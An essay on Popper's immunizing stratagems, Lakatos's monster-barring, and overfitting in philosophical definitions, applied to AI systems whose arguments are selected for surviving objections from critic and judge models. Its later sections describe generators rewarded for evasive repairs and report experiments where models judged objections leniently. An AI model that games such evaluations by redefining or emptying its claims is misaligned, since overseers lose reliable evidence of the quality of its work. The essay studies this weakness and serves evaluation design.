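# Immunizing stratagems in arguments selected for surviving objections

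## What Popper meant by saving a theory from refutation

An immunizing stratagem is a move that protects a claim from refutation without making the claim better supported or more informative. The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, whose *Logic of Scientific Discovery* appeared in German in 1934 and in English in 1959. Popper was concerned with how scientists protect theories from experimental results, and he saw how easy such moves are and why logic cannot forbid them. But anyone who argues can make the same moves, including people and AI systems working on philosophical questions that no experiment will settle. In those arguments, the moves are used to evade objections, and an argument can be accepted simply because no critic managed to refute it.

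### Falsifiability, and where logic stops

A theory is falsifiable if at least one possible observation would contradict it. A single black swan would contradict "All swans are white", though no number of white swans could prove it. Popper used falsifiability to distinguish empirical science from everything else. He did not offer it as a test of whether a sentence has meaning, though critics have often read him that way.

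In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, Popper dated his idea about refutation to 1919. He had noticed that Marxists, and psychoanalysts of every school, could read any conceivable event as confirming their theories. Einstein, by contrast, had written that general relativity would be untenable if gravity did not shift spectral lines towards the red. Popper concluded that anyone who proposes a scientific theory should say what would make them give it up, and that the more a theory rules out, the more informative it is.

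Refutation by experiment looks like plain deduction, and it is, but the deduction delivers less than one might expect. Lee Kelly, in *The Duhem-Quine Thesis Reconsidered*, works through a good case. In September 2011 physicists timing neutrinos from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, recorded them travelling 0.002 per cent faster than light, which relativity rules out. Write T for relativity and p for the prediction that no neutrino will outrun light. Write A₁ to Aₙ for everything else the measurement took for granted: that the clocks agreed, that the distance was right, that every cable was tight. The refutation then runs:

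- If T and A₁ and … and Aₙ are all true, then p is true.
- p is false.
- Therefore at least one of T, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

A failed prediction doesn't show which of the assumptions behind it is false. An experiment tests a hypothesis only together with auxiliary assumptions, so someone who wants to keep the hypothesis can always blame one of those instead. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. In 2011, when an experiment appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light, most physicists kept relativity and suspected an error in the measurement. Later experiments failed to reproduce the result, which was explained by a loose fibre-optic cable.

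Apart from the question of where to put the blame, a defender can also change what the words in T mean or refuse to accept the observation, without contradiction. Popper conceded all this. He wrote that nobody can ever produce a conclusive disproof of a theory, because a defender can always call the results unreliable, or call the discrepancy merely apparent and expect better understanding to remove it. Defenders of Newton had used both replies against Einstein.

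### Four stratagems and the rules against them

Popper set out the evasions in section 19 of the book, in the voice of an imaginary conventionalist opponent. Conventionalists hold that laws of nature are conventions we lay down, not descriptions that could turn out false. On this view, the laws of mechanics help define what an accurate clock is, so no clock reading could count against them. Popper thought the position consistent and did not expect to refute it, but he objected to its effect on inquiry. He called its four characteristic moves "conventionalist stratagems", and section 20 gives a rule against each.

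The most familiar immunizing stratagem is to add an ad hoc hypothesis, whose only purpose is to explain away a result that contradicts the theory. When neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light, a defender of relativity might have proposed that some unknown influence in the rock sped them up on those days and would never act again. Popper's rule was to accept an added hypothesis only if it makes the enlarged theory easier to test than the old one.

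Another stratagem is to change a definition. When an experiment in 2011 seemed to show neutrinos outrunning light, a defender of relativity could have said that the particles were not neutrinos, because a neutrino is by definition a particle that cannot travel faster than light. In *Unended Quest* Popper gave the simpler example of someone who sees a black swan and denies that it is a swan. He thought such evasions were usually dishonest. He allowed scientists to change a definition only if the change was useful and they made it openly, treating the result as a new theory that had to be tested from the beginning.

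The defender can also doubt the experimenter, who may have been careless, biased or lying. This is sometimes the right response, and Popper accepted it from physicists faced with reports of occult phenomena. So under his rule, a result can falsify a theory only if other people can reproduce it, and a reproducible result stands until a counter-experiment overturns it.

Last, the defender can doubt the theoretician. Whoever derived the prediction may have made a mistake, and a cleverer physicist may one day show that relativity allows faster-than-light neutrinos. Popper's rule is to disregard derivations that nobody has yet produced.

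Popper added, as a general rule, that whenever we find that a stratagem has rescued a theory, we should test the theory again and reject it if the circumstances require. Alan Forrester quotes this rule alongside the opponent's speech in *Popper vs Conventionalism*.

Kelly argues that the physicists of 2011 did not break these rules, although they blamed the equipment before they had found anything wrong with it. The result failed to recur, and others could check their eventual explanation independently of relativity. Kelly seems right, and the case also shows how hard it is to recognize an evasion from its wording alone. "Something must be wrong with the apparatus" was reasonable in September 2011, but it would have been an evasion if other laboratories had kept getting the same result for years and no one had found a fault.

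Popper likewise concluded, in general terms, that analysing a theory's logical form cannot show whether it is an empirical theory or a set of disguised definitions. One has to look at what its holders do when it runs into difficulty. Falsifiability therefore depends partly on their conduct. Popper compared the rules of method to the rules of chess, and he added a supreme rule that the others must never protect any statement in science against falsification.

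Popper accepted the obvious complaint that the rules of a game bind only those who choose to play. He defended his rules by their fruitfulness, and Kelly grants that this defence will not satisfy anyone who wants a procedure that establishes truth or falsity beyond revision. The whole remedy depends on scientists wanting to find out if they are wrong. Most do, which gives them an independent reason to adopt the rules and makes the defence a fair one for science.

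In a passage that Forrester also quotes, Popper says the aim of the empirical method is to select the fittest theory by exposing all the candidates to "the fiercest struggle for survival". A sentence or two earlier, he had already defined that method as one that excludes ways of evading refutation. Without that exclusion, some theories will survive because their defenders were good at evading.

### From "stratagem" to "immunization"

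Popper came to think "conventionalist stratagem" a very clumsy term and replaced it with "immunization", a word he called excellent. He took it from Hans Albert, a German philosopher who applied Popper's ideas to the social sciences, and cited Albert's 1967 book on economics and sociology for the phrase "immunization against criticism". While *Unended Quest* was in proof, the philosopher David Miller told Popper that Arthur Pap had already used "immunization" in this way, in a footnote to a paper on Rudolf Carnap, and Popper added a line to say so.

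The new phrase applies to more cases than the old one. Popper's 1934 list is about evading observations. Criticism includes any reason for thinking a claim false, even an imagined counterexample, so a person can immunize a theory of justice as easily as a theory of gravity. This broader scope suited the direction Popper's followers were taking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry describes critical rationalism, the school that grew out of his work, as the project of extending his approach to all areas of thought and action. In each area, the critical rationalist tries to criticize beliefs instead of justifying them. Albert wrote a systematic version of the view.

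### Questions without an answer key

Anyone could have found the loose cable, whatever they thought of relativity, but for many questions outside science, critics have no such fact to check. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual, roughly, if we can't realistically get at a ground-truth answer and there is no widely accepted method for resolving it. People can still make progress on such questions by considering and debating arguments. Whether we have free will is a conceptual question, and so are most questions in ethics. Whether a given chemical causes cancer is not, because researchers agree on how to find out. Many subjects include both kinds of question. In voting theory, we can prove whether a set of axioms is consistent, but which properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual question.

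The definition depends on the claim that arguments are easier to assess than conclusions. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this claim with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. It is hard to say whether utilitarianism is true, but much easier to say that its trouble with infinite quantities of well-being is a real difficulty, that this difficulty is less central than the theory's clash with ordinary moral intuitions, and that it becomes almost irrelevant if the utilitarian was only talking about finite cases.

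One dataset contains 951 objections to 442 short position texts. Each objection was rated by hand on criteria such as how central the point under attack was and how successful the attack was. One of the positions is a trick argument that supposedly derives an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken because the premise only reports what somebody believes, and three raters gave the objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Another objection is that the "ought" is hidden in the second premise, which amounts to the claim that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1.

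Such close agreement on a philosophical point is encouraging, but the case is clear-cut, and Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings. The dataset is therefore better evidence that one careful reader can rate objections consistently than that careful readers in general would agree.

AI developers have a practical interest in this. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined what it would take to automate alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. He is fairly optimistic about the large part of it that resembles ordinary science. Some of the research is conceptual, though, and the main way to evaluate those results is for people to think about them, which he regards as a comparatively weak check. That weakness matters for automation because developers need to recognize good work to improve the system that produces it, whether or not they train the system directly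 on an evaluator's verdicts.

These points make it seem likely that developers will judge much AI work on conceptual questions by whether it survives criticism. They cannot mark the conclusion right or wrong, but they can ask whether anyone finds a serious fault in the argument. They could also ask for an overall score or a choice between two essays, but an evaluator who has to give one will probably start by looking for faults. Human experts cannot do all of this work. The people who built the dataset took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate one short objection, so a single expert would need roughly 80 to 240 hours to rate 951 of them. Training a model can require far more verdicts than that, and the obvious way to save time is to have other models raise the objections and perhaps rule on them too. The risk is that these models will misjudge objections, as Anthropic's Opus 4, a language model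 from 2025, did when it gave the mistaken objection about Aunt Dahlia 0.9 out of 1 for strength.

### Generator, critic and judge

The arrangement has three roles. A generator produces arguments and benefits when they survive. A critic raises objections to an argument, and a judge decides whether each objection succeeds. An argument survives if the judge upholds no objection to it. A doctoral student, an external examiner and a board of examiners can fill these roles, as can three copies of the same language model.

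The AI case differs mostly in the amount of selection pressure, meaning how strongly the process favours survivors. A philosopher who writes one paper and answers two referees is under some pressure. A system that writes a thousand drafts, puts each through ten rounds of objections and keeps the few that survive is under far more. If developers then train the system on those few, its next thousand drafts will resemble them. Slippery key words will become more common if drafts containing them survive more often, even if nobody intends an evasion.

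Popper's remedy is poorly suited to arguments selected for surviving objections. He asked investigators to decide not to use stratagems, and he could count on many of them wanting to know when they were wrong. A generator is rewarded when its arguments survive, so any rule against evasion has to come from whoever designs the critic and the judge. Those designers need to know what evasions look like when no experiment is involved.

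The claim that everyone always acts from self-interest is bold because it rules out every act that a person does for someone else's sake and to their own detriment. The standard objection is the soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save the people around him. He expects to die within seconds, so he can hardly be seeking any benefit for himself. The generator can now save the claim from this objection in at least four ways.

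Suppose someone claims that people always act from self-interest, and a critic cites a soldier who threw himself on a grenade to save his friends. A defender can narrow the claim to say that people mostly act from self-interest, in business and other everyday dealings. The defender can also redefine "self-interest" as doing what one most wants to do, which for this soldier was saving his friends. A third option is to make the claim untestable by saying that a selfish motive was also at work, too deep in the soldier's mind for any evidence to show its absence. Or the defender can answer with a three-hundred-page theory of motivation in which the grenade case depends on forty other theses and no critic can find the one that fails.

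The redefinition is an example of Popper's altered definition, and the hidden motive is an ad hoc hypothesis, another of his stratagems. Burying the claim doesn't match any of his four, though he never said that the list was complete. Shrinking the claim isn't necessarily a trick. Someone who thinks about the grenade and decides that people are only mostly selfish has learned something, as long as they admit that they used to claim more.

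## How an honest repair differs from an ad hoc one

A judge has to decide whether a revision made under criticism improved the claim or merely got it past the objection. If every such revision counted as an evasion, someone who met a good objection could only abandon the claim or ignore the objection, and criticism would never improve a theory. Popper and his successors proposed ways to tell the difference, mostly with physics in mind, but some of their proposals also work for arguments that no experiment can settle.

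### Repairs that predict something new

Popper wanted an added hypothesis to make a theory easier to test, or at least no harder. The standard example of a good repair is the prediction of Neptune. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path implied by Newton's law of gravitation and the known planets. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each supposed that an undiscovered planet was pulling on it and worked out where that planet should be. In 1846 observers in Berlin looked near the predicted place and found Neptune. The two men had proposed the planet to save Newton's theory, but other people could test their proposal by looking for it, and it could easily have failed.

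Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, wanted some of the new predictions to come true as well. Boudry (2013) explains in *The Hypothesis That Saves the Day* that Lakatos expected scientists to shield a "hard core" of central claims by adjusting a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses. He thought this reasonable as long as the adjustments kept leading to discoveries. If they only accounted for failures that were already known, he called the research programme degenerating.

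Le Verrier later tried the same thing with Mercury, whose orbit also disagreed with Newton's theory. He proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Nobody confirmed a sighting, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit without it. The proposal passes Popper's test because people could look for Vulcan, but it fails the stricter test because they found nothing. That result seems right, since Le Verrier's repair was honest but false. If astronomers had responded to each failed search by proposing a fainter planet, their repairs would have been ad hoc.

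These tests are still too rough to define the difference. As Adolf Grünbaum pointed out, a hypothesis with no known test may acquire one when instruments improve. *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* reports that Popper's school never found a definition of "ad hoc" that matched scientists' use of the term, even in the school's own examples. Maxwell (1972), in *A Critique of Popper's Views on Scientific Method*, reports a further objection, that a new theory may deserve acceptance although it begins with much less content than its predecessor, because it solves a serious problem and promises to grow. Maxwell answers by treating growth in content as a long-term rule that allows short-term exceptions. This is sensible for a science that can wait decades. But a generator can always promise more content, and a judge who has to rule today on one of a thousand drafts can't wait to see whether it arrives.

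Philosophers also need a substitute for prediction, because a revised account of knowledge or justice doesn't predict observations. It does imply verdicts on cases its author had not considered, and critics can dispute those verdicts. Mathematicians are in a similar position, and Lakatos wrote the best-known study of how they revise a claim.

### Three ways to deal with a hollow cube

*Proofs and Refutations*, which Lakatos published in parts in 1963 and 1964, is a dialogue between a teacher and pupils about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler noticed that V − E + F seemed always to equal 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces of such a solid. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

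The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

1. Imagine that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a blackboard. F has fallen by one, so we now need to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the total unchanged.
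3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face, so the total stays the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

A pupil called Alpha then describes a cube with a smaller cubical hole sealed inside it. This solid has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

Delta, who admires the theorem, replies that the hollow cube is a monster, not a polyhedron. A polyhedron is a surface, he says, and the hollow cube is two surfaces, one inside the other. Alpha responds with two tetrahedra joined along an edge, which form a single connected surface for which V − E + F = 3. Delta says he never meant to include that kind of surface either. The teacher calls this monster-barring. It can dispose of any counterexample by redefining "polyhedron", the words in its definition, or the words in their definitions.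 Alpha sarcastically suggests ending the discussion for ever by defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. Lakatos notes that Richard Baltzer proposed more or less this in 1860.

Another pupil, Beta, accepts the hollow cube as a genuine exception and restricts the theorem to polyhedra without cavities. He then has to exclude polyhedra with tunnels, because a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and after that the joined tetrahedra. When the teacher asks how he can know that his list is complete, Beta narrows his claim to convex polyhedra, those with no dents or holes. This method is called exception-barring. It is more honest than Delta's approach, since Beta admits that he has given something up. But he may have given up too much, because the formula also holds for an L-shaped block, which is not convex: 12 − 18 + 8 = 2. Convexity also has nothing to do with the proof,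 so Beta's theorem does not help explain why the formula fails for the hollow cube.

The teacher looks for the step at which the proof fails. If you cut a face from the hollow cube, you cannot stretch the rest flat, so step 1 is false of that solid. He makes this step a condition of the theorem. A polyhedron is simple if it can be stretched flat after a face is removed, and the formula holds for simple polyhedra. This method is called lemma-incorporation, where a lemma is an intermediate claim in a proof. The single condition also excludes the picture frame and the joined tetrahedra, which Beta had to exclude one by one, and it keeps the L-shaped block.

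A small cube on top of a large one forms a simple polyhedron, but it breaks the formula, because 16 vertices − 24 edges + 11 faces = 3, not 2. Step 2 of the proof fails here because the top of the large cube has become a ring around the small one, and a single diagonal drawn across a ring does not cut it into two pieces. The teacher adds the condition that a diagonal must cut every face into two pieces. Gregory Currie gives the general pattern in logical notation. The conjecture is ∀x(Px → Qx), which means that every polyhedron obeys the formula. The repaired theorem is ∀x(P′x → Qx), where P′ lists the premises that the proof relied on.

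The teacher's repair is better because he took the new condition from the argument itself. The condition explains the counterexample that prompted it and also settles cases that nobody had in mind when he added it. A critic can check these things without an experiment.

Lakatos also shows how the method can go wrong. A pupil proposes a cylinder, which has 3 faces, 2 edges and no vertices, so V − E + F = 1. Alpha, who is by now attached to the improved theorem, calls the cylinder a joke. When that fails, he says the proof had always contained further assumptions, too obvious to mention, which the cylinder violates. His classmates point out that he used to laugh at Delta for doing this. Earlier in the dialogue, the teacher makes an equally bad repair by changing step 3 to say that we remove the triangles in such a way that V − E + F does not change. Another pupil, Kappa, points out that this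 makes the step trivially true.

Kappa's joke applies to much of philosophy. Suppose someone argues that everyone acts from self-interest because people always act on their own desires, and to act on one's own desire is to seek one's own benefit. The soldier on the grenade refutes the second premise, since his desire was for other people to live. If we turn that premise into a condition, the argument shows only that people whose desires aim solely at their own benefit act from self-interest, which nobody would dispute or bother to assert. The repair is honest, and it shows how little the original argument established. Euler's theorem remains informative after the same kind of repair, because we can find out whether a solid stretches flat without counting its vertices.

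### Whether anyone can avoid a refutation

In his doctoral thesis, *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, Greg Bamford (1989) argues that the notion of avoiding a refutation makes no sense. A person avoids a missile when it could have hit them but misses. But a true theory could never have been refuted, because a refutation is a proof that something is false. And once someone has proved a false theory false, the proof stands, whatever the theory's defenders do afterwards.

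In Popper's black swan example, according to Bamford, a biologist who makes whiteness part of what "swan" means has begun to use an old sentence to express a new proposition, which is true by definition. The old proposition about birds is still false. Bamford contrasts this with immunizing a cat, which protects the same animal from a disease that might have killed it. People who "immunize" Marx's theory of revolution by reinterpreting it have replaced it with a different theory.

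Bamford's argument seems logically right, and when somebody reports that a claim has survived an objection, it is useful to ask which claim. But the argument doesn't show that Popper's complaint was baseless. Bamford himself grants that people can protect a belief by refusing to examine the arguments against it, and that the reinterpreters of Marx avoid admitting that Marx was wrong. In a system that selects arguments for survival, a generator has a reason to avoid an adverse verdict. If it keeps its sentence but changes the meaning, and the judge accepts the result, the system will record that the original claim survived. The generator is then rewarded for defending something it no longer asserts, even though no proposition has escaped disproof.

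Bamford also relies on a strict sense of "refutation". He knows that Popper often meant only that the scientific community had accepted evidence that contradicts a theory. The community can later change its mind about that evidence, so a theory refuted in this weaker sense can become unrefuted, which Bamford regards as an embarrassing kind of relativism. For conceptual questions, though, the weaker sense is usually the only one available. Few objections to utilitarianism, for example, are proofs. A judge who upholds or dismisses one may be mistaken, and a defender who gets a mistaken verdict reversed has done nothing wrong.

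Bamford's most useful argument is that there is nothing wrong with moving to a weaker theory, one with less content. If we learn that a bold claim is false, we ought to stop believing it, and it would be strange to reject the modest claim that remains just because it is modest. This counts against applying Popper's test mechanically, since the person who now says that people are mostly selfish would fail it. They only need to admit the change, as the teacher in Lakatos's dialogue does. He says that he could save face by explaining what he had "meant" by a boundary triangle, but that this would be dishonest, and he admits that he is replacing one version of his lemma with another.

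Bamford's account of Neptune suggests that we can also assess a repair by how much reason there was to believe the assumption it gives up. Astronomers in the 1840s knew very little about the region beyond Uranus and had assumed, for convenience, that nothing there was pulling on the planet. Newton's law, however, had a great deal of evidence behind it. It was therefore rational to blame the assumption before anyone had seen Neptune, and it would have been rational even if the search had failed.

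### Excuses that would fit anything

Most philosophers who write about ad hoc hypotheses argue over hard cases from the history of physics, but Boudry starts with reasoning that almost everyone can see is bad. To explain failed experiments, some parapsychologists have suggested that sceptical observers give off a negative influence that cancels psychic powers, which one author named "catapsi". When a prediction from a birth date fails, an astrologer may say that the position of the stars at conception also matters. If Freud could find no trace of the childhood trauma his theory required, he sometimes said the patient had inherited the memory of an ancestor's trauma.

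On Boudry's account, a move is ad hoc if it merely explains away particular anomalies and yields no independent prediction or other explanatory benefit. The case against it is stronger if it could explain away any failure. It is stronger still if people make the move only when they need it, as when an astrologer brings up the moment of conception only after a prediction fails.

This test works better than one based on logical form. Catapsi could have been a respectable hypothesis. Its supporters could have predicted that equally well-controlled experiments run entirely by believers would succeed, and agreed to drop the idea if those failed too. It is an excuse because they left it too vague to commit them to anything. The hidden selfish motive that supposedly moved the soldier has the same faults. One could ascribe it to anyone for any action, and nobody mentions it when the example is a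 shopkeeper.

The weak point is the phrase "other explanatory benefit", because Boudry doesn't say how much benefit is enough. This matters a great deal in philosophy, where independent predictions are rare. The polyhedra example suggests that a repair has explanatory benefit if it accounts for several objections at once, or if it explains why the original claim looked true. In arguments generally, then, an ad hoc repair is a change made only to answer one objection, with no new consequence that anyone could test or dispute.

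People often support the charge that a repair is ad hoc by pointing to motive, saying that someone made it only because she can't bear to give up her theory. Boudry allows this as a shorthand. Wanting to save a theory doesn't make the repair bad, as Le Verrier and Adams showed, but a strong wish to save it is a reason to look harder. Motive is less informative when a machine argues. A generator is rewarded for surviving objections whether its repair is brilliant or empty, so the incentive doesn't help a judge tell a brilliant repair from an empty one.

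### Overfitting and the definition of knowledge

It is often hard to tell whether a single repair was ad hoc. A long series of repairs is easier to judge, because it tends to produce a fault statisticians call overfitting.

Suppose that a quantity y equals x. Someone measures it at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and gets 0, 1, 2 and, by mistake, 4. The equation y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)/6 passes exactly through all four points, but at x = 10 it gives 130, when the right answer is 10. The best-fitting straight line misses all four points slightly, and at x = 10 it gives 12.8. The more flexible equation did worse because it fitted the mistake exactly, along with the correct measurements.

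Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, thinks that analytic philosophers have been overfitting for decades. A polynomial with n adjustable coefficients can pass through any n data points with different values of x. When new points arrive, the old curve usually misses them, and the theorist needs a new curve with more coefficients, which may behave differently elsewhere. Scientists therefore try to limit a model's degrees of freedom, roughly the number of parts they can adjust independently. With fewer degrees of freedom, a bad measurement stands out from the pattern and somebody may notice it.

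Philosophers test theories against our judgments about imagined cases, much as scientists test theirs against measurements. Many philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described a man called Smith who has excellent evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. Smith's belief is true and justified, but most people deny that it is knowledge.

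The obvious repair is to add that the belief must not rest on a falsehood. But a driver who looks at the only real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts and thinks "that's a barn" relies on no falsehood, and many philosophers deny that the driver knows. We might then add that the method has to be reliable in the surroundings, but another counterexample may follow. Williamson describes how philosophers kept adding an "and" when a definition let in too much and an "or" when it left out too much. A change that fixed one problem often caused another, and the definitions grew longer without stabilizing. He compares them to the epicycles that ancient astronomers added to their planetary orbits, and to the degenerating programmes that Lakatos described. He also doubts that we could apply the word "know" as quickly as we do if its meaning were so complicated.

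Williamson's diagnosis depends on some verdicts about imagined cases being wrong. In *Heuristics* (2023), he warns that there are fool's counterexamples, as there is fool's gold. He thinks people judge imagined cases with quick rules of thumb that usually work but sometimes mislead almost everybody in the same way, so philosophers can agree on a verdict that is wrong. If he is right, discarding a theory after a single counterexample will eliminate some true theories, and patching the theory each time will build the errors into it.

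Williamson rejects the idea of using this to rescue the old definition by calling Gettier's cases fool's counterexamples. Defenders of the idea would have to identify the misleading rule of thumb, show independently that people use it, show that it produces the verdict about Smith, and explain why "know" still refers to justified true belief. He knows of no promising attempt. He thinks the original definition was already a patchwork of unrelated conditions, and that there is no correct definition of the kind philosophers were looking for.

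This makes the Gettier literature a slightly awkward example of overfitting, since on his view no amount of restraint would have led to the right answer. He also concedes that philosophers can rarely count the degrees of freedom in a theory, and that adding more is sometimes worthwhile. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, for example, Saul Kripke added a parameter for possible worlds to logicians' formal models, which transformed the study of necessity and possibility. The teacher's theorem about polyhedra gained two conditions after two counterexamples, but this wasn't overfitting, because the conditions came from the proof. The warning sign is a series of added clauses motivated only by the objections.

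Philosophers of science disagree about whether a theory gains more support from facts it predicted than from facts its author already knew and built it to fit. They call fitting a theory to known facts accommodation. All repairs are accommodation, so if accommodation were bad in itself, every repair would be suspect. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that it is defective only when the method used fails to guard against overfitting. If they are right, a judge has reason to mark down a repair when the arguer was free to add as many clauses as it took to meet the objection, but not just because the repair came after the objection.

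Accommodation may even have one advantage over prediction. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that data a theory accommodated are less likely to be fabricated or manipulated than data it predicted. Similarly, in philosophy, someone already committed to universal self-interest may bend their verdict on the soldier to suit the theory, which is harder to do if they reached the verdict first.

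### Fifty rounds of counterexample and repair

Philosophy students sometimes play a game in which they propose a definition, find a counterexample, repair the definition and repeat. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play it for many more rounds than most students would. They chose ten nouns and ten verbs, and Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple opening definition for each. A friend, for instance, was "a person you like who also likes you". One model instance described a case that the definition got wrong, another revised the definition, and the cycle began again. Drucker and Mahowald instructed the repairer not to change the subject, trivialize the definition or merely list exceptions.

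In the longest runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random in 120 chains of 50 rounds each, or 6,000 cycles in all. In separate 10-round runs totaling 1,200 cycles, Claude Opus 4.5 played both parts. Opus 4.5 also judged whether sampled counterexamples were valid and scored the definitions from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for conciseness.

Over the 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Its accuracy score rose a little in the first two rounds and then stayed flat, while its conciseness score fell from 4.9 to 1.7. The share of counterexamples that the judge considered valid dropped from 48 to 9 per cent. Despite the instructions, the long definitions turned into lists of special cases. It made little difference whether the models could see the earlier rounds.

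About half of the objections to the opening definitions failed, and by the end more than nine in ten did, but the judge rated the final definitions no more accurate than those from the second round. A system that scored arguments only by survival would have counted the higher share of failed objections as progress. The accuracy scale is coarse and may have hidden small gains, but the definitions didn't become more accurate in proportion to the number of objections that failed.

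The judge accepted only 21 per cent of the counterexamples it examined in the mixed chains, so most of the repairs answered invalid objections. The next model had to revise the definition anyway, because no step in the loop filtered out bad objections. Williamson warns about this situation, though he had far less bad data in mind. The runs in which Opus 4.5 worked alone also show some of the instability he would expect. In the definitions of "expert", the requirement that an expert understand principles as well as know facts appeared and disappeared about four times per chain.

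The true proportion of bad objections was probably higher, because the judge was lenient. Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy rated 60 counterexamples from the early rounds of the Opus 4.5 chains. On average they accepted 32 per cent, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60 per cent. Of the 300 human ratings, 108 disagreed with the model's verdict, and 96 of those rejected a counterexample that the model had accepted. One disputed counterexample to a definition of "game" was children's make-believe without rules. Four of the five people said this isn't a game. Opus 4.5 classified it as one, and cited developmental psychologists and game theorists to support this.

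The human raters did not agree closely with each other either. Pairs of them scored between 0.10 and 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Opus 4.5 scored between 0.23 and 0.46 with the individual raters, so its judgments of which counterexamples were better resembled theirs. Its main fault was accepting too many counterexamples. In a system that selects arguments, a judge with this fault would force generators to keep repairing claims that needed no repair.

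Drucker and Mahowald suggest that the models may have treated length as a sign of quality. If so, correcting for that bias might help. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may do better. In the experiment, the more capable Opus 4.5 produced valid counterexamples 36 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the mixed group, though its rate also fell steeply after the opening rounds.

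No humans played the game under the same conditions, so we can't tell from the study whether the fault lies with language models or with the game. Drucker and Mahowald believe that human philosophers have often improved their definitions by this method, over much longer periods, and they mention work on causation. Williamson thinks the definitions in that same tradition grew longer without converging. If he is right, the models may have done in 50 rounds roughly what philosophers did with "knowledge" after 1963.

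## Shrinking the claim until objections miss it

In Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, the models answered each counterexample by making the definition longer. An arguer can often just claim less. For example, someone might answer the case of the soldier on the grenade by saying that people are only mostly selfish. This can be honest, but it becomes a problem when the claim keeps shrinking until little is left, or when the arguer still takes credit for the original claim.

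### Four ways to claim less

The most familiar retreat is to a weaker quantifier, from "all" to "most" or from "most" to "some". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) describes a careful version by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. His "predominant egoism" holds that people rarely act unselfishly, and that they typically do so when the sacrifice is small and the benefit to others large, or when they are helping friends, family or a favourite cause. This allows for a soldier who dies to save his comrades, but it would be false if people regularly gave up a great deal for strangers. The entry calls it empirically plausible and not trivial, which seems fair.

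The weaker claim supports fewer conclusions, though. Some people have argued from universal egoism that morality cannot require uncompensated sacrifices, because nobody can be moved to make them and a moral judgment must be able to move the person who makes it. Predominant egoism can't support this argument, because under it, people sometimes do make such sacrifices. A critic who accepts the weaker claim should therefore check whether the arguer is still drawing conclusions that need the stronger one.

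An arguer can also keep "everyone" and add a condition, as in "everyone acts from self-interest unless someone they love is in danger." A soldier who loved his comrades is then no longer a counterexample, but a passer-by who risks her life purely for the sake of a stranger's child still is. A broader condition makes the claim rule out less, and "unless they are acting for someone else's sake" would leave nothing to dispute.

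The arguer can also restrict the claim to the cases examined. "In the purchases we studied, buyers acted from self-interest" doesn't cover the next purchase, let alone a soldier who throws himself on a grenade. To refute it, a critic would have to show that the researchers misjudged one of the purchases they studied.

The most drastic retreat replaces the claim with a comment on the evidence: "These observations do not by themselves establish that everyone acts from self-interest." No finite number of observations could establish a claim about everyone, so the comment would be true even if everyone acted selflessly, and it rules out nothing about how people behave.

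A toy example lets us count what each retreat gives up. Suppose the world contains only ten acts, each selfish or unselfish. Researchers have examined three and found them all selfish. The other seven could turn out in 2⁷ = 128 ways. In two of those seven acts, someone the agent loves is in danger.

| Claim | What would refute it | Possibilities ruled out, of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten acts are selfish | One unselfish act among the seven | 127 |
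| All are selfish unless a loved one is in danger | One unselfish act among the five where no loved one is in danger | 124 |
| Most are selfish (at least six) | Five or more unselfish acts among the seven | 29 |
| The three examined acts were selfish | A mistake in the examination | 0 |
| The examined acts do not by themselves establish that all ten are selfish | A proof that they do | 0 |

The numbers depend on the set-up. If a loved one were in danger in all seven unexamined acts, the conditional claim would also rule out nothing. But the example helps explain why people miss these retreats. Anyone who believes that all ten acts are selfish must also accept the next three claims in the table, so an arguer can move from the first claim to the fourth without contradicting their earlier claims.

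### The invisible gardener

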